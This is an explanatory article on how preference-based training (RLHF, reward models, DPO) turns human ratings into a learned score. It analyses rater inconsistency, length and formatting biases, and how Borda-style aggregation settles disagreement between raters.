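# Learned proxies for human approval and what people value in preference-based training

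## How a system is trained on human approval

Preference-based training methods shape an AI system using records of which outputs people preferred. Developers apply them mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text from a large body of writing. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each output a score. Developers then adjust the original model until its outputs score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

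The method exists because many tasks have no answer key. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book. In February 2025, two commercial chatbots received the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the popular belief that a goldfish remembers only three seconds, so that every lap of the bowl feels new. No test can establish which poem is better, but a person can still pick one. Picking is much easier than writing, since people can often recognize the better of two answers even when they couldn't have written it themselves.

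### What the choice stands for

Suppose a teacher asks for the goldfish poem to read to a class, sees A and B side by side, and clicks A. "What the teacher wants" can mean four different things.

The click is the recorded choice, or approval, and is all that reaches the training data. It may not match the teacher's preference. The teacher may like B better but click on A because it came first or was quicker to read. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Lambert applies the point to preference data. Considered value is what the teacher would endorse on reflection, with the relevant information. The teacher might favor B after reading both poems aloud and learning that thirty other classes had received nearly the same couplets. The actual benefit is what the poem does for the people it reaches, for example, whether the children enjoy it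 or try a verse of their own. The teacher could be wrong about that even after long reflection.

For many requests the four probably agree, but the training procedure doesn't check that they do. A reward model can get better at predicting clicks without getting better at predicting which poem the children will like. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, the publisher's summary of a chapter of Lambert's book, makes a related distinction between empirical alignment (observable performance on tasks) and value alignment (fidelity to deeper and often contested values), and places current practice mainly in the first category.

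### Collecting preference pairs

Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example conversations, so that it follows instructions. The resulting model, before any training against a reward, is called the base policy. It is a probability distribution over outputs. For the goldfish prompt, it gives some probability to A, some to B, and a little to each of a vast number of other poems. The developers draw two outputs for one prompt and ask a rater to choose between them. The prompt, the two outputs and the rater's choice form a preference pair.

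Raters can often give more information than the training uses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes some early work at Anthropic in which raters placed each comparison on an eight-point scale. The developers then reduced each answer to a binary signal, so "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" became the same record. Other interfaces allow a tie, or collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown. If a rater compares two dreary poems about a goldfish and picks the less dreary one, the record looks the same as if both poems were good.

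### Fitting the reward model

The usual reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that gives one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. That chance rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher, about 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and about 95% if it scores 3 points higher.

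Fitting means choosing the model's parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

A reward model that scores the chosen poem 1 point above the other has a loss of 0.31 on that pair, while one that scores it 1 point below has a loss of 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets wrong.

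When choices conflict, training settles on a finite gap between the scores. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose poem A over poem B. The average loss is 0.69 if the two poems have equal scores, 0.58 if A leads by 1, and 0.67 if A leads by 2, so the best fit is a gap of about 1. This gap measures how lopsided the choices are, not how much better A is. It would be the same whether 73 raters firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or every rater wavers and picks A about three times in four.

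Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that only score differences matter. Scores of 1 and 0 for the two poems predict the same choices as scores of 501 and 500. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant added to the scores can differ from one prompt to the next. Pairwise data alone therefore can't show whether a goldfish poem is better than an explanation of tax law, even if it scored higher, or what score an answer needs to count as good.

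The standard justification for representing preferences with a single number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. They showed that one utility function can represent someone's preferences if those preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular. Lambert therefore regards the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

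### Training the system against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developers train the system to score well, but not at any price. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and its scores are less trustworthy elsewhere. The usual objective therefore trades reward against distance from the base policy. Writing π for the system in training and π_base for the base policy, it is to maximise

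average of r(y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where y is an output drawn from π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the system's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the system favours outputs that the base policy would rarely have written. The number β is the optimization pressure: the larger it is, the less the distance costs. (Much of the literature, Lambert included, gives the letter β to the weight on the distance term itself, which is the inverse.)

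The objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call this distribution π*, the objective equals (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best distribution. In practice, reinforcement learning approaches this solution by sampling outputs, scoring them and shifting probability towards those with higher scores.

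Suppose the base policy writes only the two poems, A and B, equally often, and A scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained system writes A 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who chose it. With β = 5, it writes A more than 99% of the time, even though 27% of raters chose B. The result also depends on the base policy. If the base policy writes A only 20% of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to about 40%. A poem to which the base policy gives zero probability will never appear, however high its score.

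Best-of-N uses the score with less compute. Developers draw N outputs from the base policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. With N = 16, the kept poem is on average at about the 94th percentile of the base policy's poems, as ranked by the reward model. This does not change the base policy, although developers can then fine-tune it on the kept outputs, a procedure called rejection sampling.

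Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the reward-versus-distance objective also uses their size. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, states that any two reward models with the same rankings will yield the same training outcomes, which is true for best-of-N but not in general. Doubling every score keeps the rankings the same but has the same effect as doubling β, which in the even case above would raise A from 73% to 88%.

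Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the system directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above so that the system's probabilities, relative to the base policy's, serve as the score, and then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the pairs.

### Reward models that write, and AI judges

A generative reward model is a language model trained to state which output is better, often after writing a critique. An AI judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model given a prompt rather than special training. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert treats the two as one kind and reports that they tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward-model accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a paper on a language model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, cites several studies for the opposite view, that generative reward models generalise better than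 Bradley-Terry ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lambert's example is a judge that works from a prompt alone, whereas NVIDIA trained its generative reward model on human preference data, including votes from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

A generative reward model's written critique is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual training supervises only the final verdict. If the raters picked poem A, a model that picks A for a silly reason earns the same reward as one that picks it for a good reason.

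### Where developers still train on preferences

Christiano and colleagues established the method in 2017, when they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using people's comparisons of short video clips. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to written summaries in 2020. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow many kinds of instructions, and later chatbots adopted the same method.

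Preference training has since become less common in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists rule-based checks, trained reward models and AI judges as the three main kinds of proxy reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a rule-based check used on 2,847 competition problems. The training system compiled the model's program, ran it against tests, and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) instead reports using models to verify answers in science and mathematics, which worked slightly better than a standard mathematics checker. Both methods require a correct answer to check against. *StoryAlign* (2026) explains that the approach does not carry over to stories because writing has no standardized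 solution.

Training now combines the two kinds of reward. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA sent each training sample either to a verifier or to a reward model. It also trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. It then used that teacher, along with specialists in reasoning, vision and other skills, to train the final model. The alignment teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. The second stage aimed partly at the kind of chat quality that Arena votes measure, so human approval was part of the target as well as the training signal.

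Chinese developers divide the work in similar ways. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, scoring models and generative reward models for tasks that include writing, role-play and translation. Its developers found the scoring models efficient but easier to exploit through superficial patterns, and the generative ones more robust but noisier. They also added responses by human experts, because training on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the same network writes the answers and judges them against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. Each score therefore depends on fewer human choices and more on the standards already present in the network.

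Less is public about the leading closed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers do to help improve the company's models, but the phrase doesn't specify how the selections are used in training. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

In any of these designs, the score can diverge from what people value at many points between the teacher's click and the finished system. The teacher may click in haste or be swayed by the order of the poems, and might choose differently tomorrow. One score combines the choices of raters who disagree, and it may match nobody's taste. The reward model may learn to reward rhyme or length because winning poems often had them. Training then favours whatever scores highest, including poems that score high by mistake. A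 poem that pleases at first sight may have no value to the class a week later. It is uncertain how well reward models identify good poems, and expert and general readers may disagree about which poems are good. A system that has learned to produce one winning goldfish poem may give it to everyone who asks. If a school then uses the system to mark the children's own poems, the learned score becomes the standard for their work too.

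## What a rating records

The teacher who clicked poem A may have had no preference and chosen only because the form required a choice. In the training data, that single click looks the same as one that reflects a firm preference.

### Answers without opinions behind them

Survey researchers encountered this problem decades before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers that were close to random. They seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Position* and argue that much preference data has the same weakness.

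The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have relevant values but form a preference only when asked, from whichever considerations come to mind. The preference therefore depends on how the question is asked. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one option but gave the other a higher number when asked to put a number on each. This matters for AI training because some datasets record choices and others record ratings.

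Raters can also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and another easy to act on. Two raters who disagree about a reply to a grieving user may therefore have the same values but different readings of the question. Their disagreement may also be stable, with each giving the same rating again a month later.

Even purely random non-attitudes affect a reward model. In the earlier case, 73 of 100 raters choose poem A, giving it a lead of about 1 point. If 40 of the 100 have no opinion and choose at random, about 20 of them pick A, so the other 60 split 53 to 7, which alone would give A a lead of about 2 points. Random answers shrink the lead but don't reverse it. If those 40 instead all click the longer poem, and that poem is B, the count becomes 53 to 47 and A's lead falls to 0.12. With seven more such raters, B would win.

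### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two datasets in which the same person had rated similar things more than once. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, PRISM, for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial topics. Up to four models answered each person's opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the person did not see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn.

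Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. Most of the requests lie in between because the researchers wanted cases on which people disagree.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings among those each person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help. Another person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording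 and 0 in another.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the examples. In PRISM, the search matched only the prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had the same answer as well as the same prompt. In nearly all the others, the person had given different scores to different answers, as the slider is meant to let them do. The paper's appendix reports a rate of 55% across a wider set of 43,933 PRISM pairs, but this figure probably has the same problem on a larger scale, since each opening message in PRISM received up to four answers.

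When the researchers also required the model to be the same, 44 cases remained, which they sorted by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in carrying out the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. The "Hello" ratings are a non-attitude. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54. This is a constructed preference, because a reader could see the reply as balanced or as evasive.

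All 44 cases were in the sample because their scores disagreed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that, without a count of identical exchanges that people rated alike, the 57% classified as non-attitudes can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The type of message was also one of the sorting criteria, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages were classified as non-attitudes. Some of the repeated ratings may also have been made at the same time. Several of the prompts, such as a thank-you for some advice, seem to come from the middle of a conversation, where PRISM showed two answers from one model together. For a simple message those answers could be identical, and a person who saw two copies of one reply, each with its own slider, might well have moved the sliders apart.

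The PluriHarms figure has a different weakness, because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of them differ in meaning. In one of those four pairs, the first prompt is about how a school records its pupils' grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps on them. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51. A rater who scored the second prompt 20 points higher made the distinction the researchers expected, but counts as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. According to the appendix's figures, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs are of this kind. The way Li and colleagues built the dataset may have made such pairs likely. A language model wrote eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same starting prompt.

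The other three pairs make the same request in different words, at least in the judgement of the one researcher who compared them. On these, 70.8% of the ratings agreed to within 15 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. Disagreement varied a great deal between the three:

| Pair of equivalent prompts | Average harm scores | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
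| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding reactor safety controls | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, since raters on average found one of them 15 points worse. The app prompts are better evidence of unstable judgement. Their averages are almost equal, so the large individual swings in each direction cancelled out. Roughly one person in five gave very different answers to these two nearly identical borderline questions, while hardly anyone did so on an obviously harmless question.

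### Whether consistent raters are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so treating all raters alike makes the combined verdict too lenient. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected if that rater's scores were grouped at random. They treat a low ratio as a sign of consistency. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and across all raters the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

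A ceiling effect could explain part of this. Suppose one rater gives five requests on the same theme scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A stricter rater finds each request 40 points worse but can't go above 100, so all five get 100. The stricter rater's variance on this theme is zero, which looks like perfect consistency, although both raters judged with equal care. Dividing by the rater's overall variance only partly corrects for this. If someone's scores bunch near 100 on every theme, both variances shrink. If they bunch only on the most serious themes, the ratio falls for those themes and can rise for milder ones. The net effect depends on the mix of themes, and the published figures aren't enough to determine it.

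The ratio is also an odd measure of consistency for this dataset, because prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions children gets a low ratio, while one who gives 20 to a parent's question about online safety and 95 to a predator's question gets a high ratio and a lower average. Some raters whom the study treats as inconsistent and permissive may have been better at distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones.

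The paper's most quoted figure is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To get it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and checked whether most of a panel scored the prompt above 50. Compared with panels from the whole group, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the two counts added together, 28 of 150, in which case it overstates the effect of filtering. The effect would probably be even smaller in ordinary data, because PluriHarms contains many borderline requests, where a small shift in the average can change the verdict.

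One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that inconsistency is just noise, which better statistical models could absorb. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth learning from, but they argue that different failures need different remedies. A developer should discard a random rating of a greeting, but rewrite a question that people read in different ways. They add that ordinary noise would not skew towards permissive ratings. Their argument about remedies is sound, but the one about direction depends on how reliable the ratio behind it is.

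They argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persist among raters who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently. The three equivalent pairs support this argument. Largely the same people rated all three, so carelessness alone should have affected the pairs about equally, yet large gaps were more than four times as common for the app and reactor prompts as for the Goldman Sachs prompt.

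### Checking by asking again

One remedy is to ask some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater can't rely on remembering the earlier answer. Each rater needs 15 to 20 repeats for a usable estimate. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A more thorough version also rewords 10–15% of the items to see whether the wording changes the ratings.

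Developers could then leave out unstable ratings or give them less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether this produces a better reward model. If people are least consistent about borderline and value-laden questions, a crude filter for consistency will remove more of the data on those questions, and the reward model will learn mostly from the easy ones.

Repeating a comparison can't reveal that two raters understand "helpful" differently, since each may apply their own reading consistently. To find such differences, researchers have to interview raters or compare response patterns between groups. Consistency also doesn't show that a preference is a good guide to anything, because someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it would pass every repetition test.

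### What people say they want and what they rate highly

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM to compare what people say they want from an AI system with what they rate highly. Before their conversations, participants scored the importance of various attributes, and the study uses seven of these scores: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the person's own values. Helpfulness and factuality averaged about 90 out of 100, while fit with one's own values averaged 54. The researchers then examined 29,347 opening-turn responses rated by 1,396 of these participants.

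For each response they computed twelve features from the text. Seven were attempts to measure the attributes in the survey. As a proxy for factuality, for example, they counted figures and capitalised words per hundred words. The other five were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and the language of refusals and AI disclaimers.

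Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest link with ratings of any feature Chen and colleagues measured. With the other features held equal, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. The corresponding figure was 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt, 1.9 for lists and headings, and 1.6 for coherence. Refusal language lowered the score by 2.1 points, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference. Length had the strongest link even though the answers differed little in length, since Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't distort the ratings.

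They also calculated how much of the variation in ratings within a conversation each group of features could explain:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer, and its position on the screen | 19.5% |
| The same, plus text measures of the seven surveyed attributes | 22.6% |
| The same, plus the five features nobody was asked about | 23.1% |
| All of these | 25.6% |

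The five features nobody was asked about therefore added 3.6 percentage points of explained variation, slightly more than the 3.1 points from the seven that were meant to match people's stated priorities. Neither group explains much, and about three quarters of the variation remains unexplained with everything included. But the calculation credits the model's identity first, so if one model gets better ratings because it habitually writes longer answers, that advantage is included in the first row of the table.

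Stated priorities barely predicted which of these text measures a person rewarded. People who cared more than others about factuality, for instance, didn't reliably give higher ratings to answers with more names and figures. Averaged over the seven attributes, a one-standard-deviation rise in stated importance changed the weight on the matching text measure by 0.09 rating points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

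The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the attributes through other people's impressions. After each conversation, participants had rated how well their favourite opening answer did on each attribute. The researchers averaged these ratings for each model across half of the participants. Among the other half, people who cared more about factuality gave higher ratings to models that the first half had found factual, and the same held on average across the seven attributes. In an analysis that included both kinds of measure, the average effect was 0.85 rating points for other people's impressions and 0.00 for the text measures. The effect disappeared when the researchers mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing concern for safety with a model's reputation for creativity, so people weren't just rewarding models that were good at everything.

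The most likely explanation is that the text measures were poor stand-ins for what readers perceive. The count of names and figures had almost no link with how factual an answer seemed. Length was more clearly linked to it, and longer answers also seemed to cover more viewpoints. A person can sincerely want factual answers and reward the ones that seem factual, even though that impression depends partly on length. But Chen and colleagues also allow for a more mundane explanation, which is that averages over many people are more reliable than a single measurement of a single text and would predict ratings better for that reason alone.

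Concrete requests were more informative. PRISM participants could write comments after each conversation, and 7% of them asked for shorter answers at least once, while 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones. These are undercounts, because the rules for detecting such requests missed most of the indirect ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Compared with someone who never mentioned length, a person who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length an estimated 6.2 points less weight, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. This is an extrapolation, because few people asked that consistently, but the link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations.

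Requests probably worked where priorities failed because they name the feature itself. A reader who writes "too long" identifies something anyone can count, whereas "factual" describes an impression that many features of a text can produce. However, requests made after the ratings in a conversation had no detectable link with the weight on length in that conversation. A comment about length may reflect a lasting taste more than a reaction to the answers just seen.

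The reasons people gave for a choice also followed their impressions. When participants said they had chosen an answer because it was factual, they had usually also rated it as factual, but the measured features of the text predicted these reasons only weakly. Developers therefore can't learn how far length or formatting influenced a choice by collecting reasons along with ratings, and have to measure those features directly.

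People's tastes for length also differ. Chen and colleagues estimate the average weight on length at 0.23, in units of each person's spread of ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights follow a normal distribution, as the statistical model assumes, about 9% of people rate longer answers lower. But with a median of six conversations per person, there were too few ratings to identify those people reliably. Knowing a person's stated priorities or past ratings barely improved predictions of their later choices. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from PRISM-X, a follow-up with some of the same participants two years later.

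### How preferences vary between datasets

PRISM is a single dataset with unusually short answers. Two research groups have developed methods for describing what people prefer across many datasets. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, such as verbosity or confidence. They then calculated how far those marks agreed with people's choices. Their measure, strength, is the agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait. It ranges from −1 to 1. If every pair differed in verbosity, a strength of 0.16 would mean that people chose the more verbose answer 58% of the time.

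That was the figure for English-language votes on Arena in the summer of 2024. Structured formatting scored about the same, at 0.17, and factual correctness, as the language model judged it, scored 0.11. In MultiPref, a dataset with ratings by experts and non-experts, the preference for verbosity was about twice as strong:

| Who chose | More verbose | More structured formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 0.16 | 0.17 |
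| MultiPref experts | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| MultiPref non-experts | 0.37 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo on MultiPref | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts, and that the language model may do so even more. But the experts' figures are only a little lower, so expertise doesn't remove most of the attraction to longer answers. Arena and MultiPref differ more than experts and non-experts do, so the choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of rater.

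Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, learned the traits from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and then had a language model describe each feature in words. With about four active features per pair, their method achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing at predicting which answer people preferred. They held length constant, since formatted answers tend to be longer, and on Arena an answer with headings, lists and bold text was still 19 percentage points more likely to win. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the preference for formatting.

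Raters can favour a feature in one dataset and dislike it in another. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, which raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. Developers often train on several datasets together, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mixture may contain contradictory signals. Developers can correct some of these signals once they find them. When the researchers relabelled the Arena examples in which voters had preferred harmful answers to refusals, the safety score on a standard test of reward models rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

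Movva and colleagues also point out that people can express a preference only about something that differs between the answers. If both goldfish poems rhyme, the teacher's click contains no information about rhyme. What people seem to care about in a dataset therefore depends partly on the answers they had to choose between. Participants in PRISM and in another dataset, Community Alignment, got the same instruction to talk about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 separate models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, the developers prompted one model to write four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in substance, for example in whether they offered practical steps or advice about mindset.

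### When length is a merit

None of these associations shows that people are wrong to prefer longer answers. A longer explanation of a tax rule may include a deadline the reader needs. Length is a bias only when the extra words raise the rating without adding anything the person would value on reflection.

In PRISM, the preference for length looks at least partly reasonable. The answers were very short, and more than three times as many people asked for longer answers as for shorter ones. Length also mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, which is when an answer has more to address. But longer answers also seemed more factual to readers, and Chen and colleagues had no independent check on whether they were. The readers were right to be impressed if the extra sentences were accurate and relevant, but not if they were padding that only made the answers seem more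 factual.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how far a model's style can move toward what voters like. In spring 2025, an experimental version competed on Arena around the time Meta released a different version to the public. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts that the Arena version had answered. They found that the Arena version was more verbose in nearly every case, and also more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted. The comparison doesn't show why Meta made the Arena version that way, or whether the extra text was useful.

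A common response is to correct for length statistically, so that an answer gets no credit for being longer. But if answers that mention the tax deadline tend to be longer, the correction also removes part of the credit for mentioning it. Without the correction, a page of filler can get as much credit as the deadline. To separate the effects of length and content, researchers would have to vary them independently, for example by showing people the same facts in 50 words and in 150, and then adding a useful fact without adding words. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment along these lines, in which people would also state their preferences about length before seeing any answers.

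## How one score is made from people who disagree

Most people in PRISM gave longer answers higher ratings, but some probably preferred short ones. A standard reward model is trained without data on who made which choice, so it gives each answer a single score for both groups. Developers seldom decide how to settle such disagreements, so the loss function used to fit the Bradley-Terry model determines how they are settled.

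### Counting wins

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They proved that a reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an output wins against randomly drawn rivals. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

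Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose there is unlimited data and each output can take any score, independently of the others. If the model predicts fewer wins for an output than it actually had, raising its score reduces the loss. If the model predicts too many, lowering the score does. At the best fit the two shares are therefore equal for every output y:

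average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = share of comparisons that y won

The left side rises with r(y), so the output with the larger share of wins has the higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this identity in a 1929 paper on ranking tournament players.

With only two outputs, the one that most people choose gets the higher score, but with three or more, the majority's favourite can lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a 2025 paper on voting rules for AI training, gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. If everyone judges every pair, red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. A reward model would therefore score red highest, although three of the five people like blue best. The paper treats this as a defect,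 but it may not be one. The comparisons don't show how much the three blue supporters like red. If they like it almost as much as blue, red is the better choice for the group, because the other two people put blue last. If they can barely stand red, blue is probably better.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring options that are widely accepted over options that are strongly supported. Critics have long said that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The goldfish poem in neat couplets, which hardly anyone minds, could outscore a stranger poem for this reason alone.

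### When the majority barely cares

The Borda count also ignores how much each win matters to the person who chose. Suppose two outputs, A and B, have the following values to users, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

B is much better on average. Giving everyone B costs each person in the majority 0.1 and gains each person in the minority 0.8. Whether B also gets the higher score depends on how reliably people pick the output they value more. Choice sharpness, k, measures this:

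P(a person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (value of A − value of B)))

With k = 0 everyone picks at random, and with a very large k everyone nearly always picks the output they value more. (Much of the research on this subject calls the quantity β, a letter that here stands for optimization pressure.) The example gives these results:

| k | Majority picks A | Minority picks B | A's share of all comparisons |
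|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 69% | 44% |
| 5 | 62% | 98% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 53% |

With k = 5, A wins about 38% of comparisons and the reward model rightly scores B higher. With k = 20, A wins about 53% and gets the higher score, even though it is the worse output. The order switches at about k = 16. A leads by only 0.11 points at k = 20, but training can enlarge the effect of that lead. If the base policy writes A and B equally often, training with β = 20 makes the system write A 91% of the time.

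More reliable choices lead to a worse result because they reduce hesitation, which carries information about strength of feeling. When k is small, the choice curve is close to a straight line, so someone who cares eight times as much departs from 50% by nearly eight times as much. At k = 1, the minority departs by 19 percentage points and the majority by 2.5, so averaging the choices comes close to averaging the values. At k = 20, the minority departs by 50 points and the majority by 38. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the minority's strong preference counts for little more than the majority's mild one.

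Noise in people's choices is useful when it comes from hesitating between two outputs they value about equally, but random clicks from people with no opinion give no information about how much anyone cares. Filtering out raters who contradict themselves, a remedy that Ghafouri and colleagues considered, could remove both kinds of noise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives others of information they need to afford college.

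They also prove that even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no method can always rank outputs by average value, because different populations can produce identical choices. The Borda order does match the order of average values if people's values scatter around each output's average independently and in the same way for every output. The 60/40 example breaks this condition because B divides people much more than A does.

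Average value is itself a debatable goal because it treats one person's 0.8 as comparable with another's and gives great weight to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits these people's influence, which is useful when their strong feelings are malicious, but it also discounts people who feel strongly because they have a real need.

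### Scores that record disagreement

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models, which give each output a range of possible scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons that don't record who chose or why. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the output.

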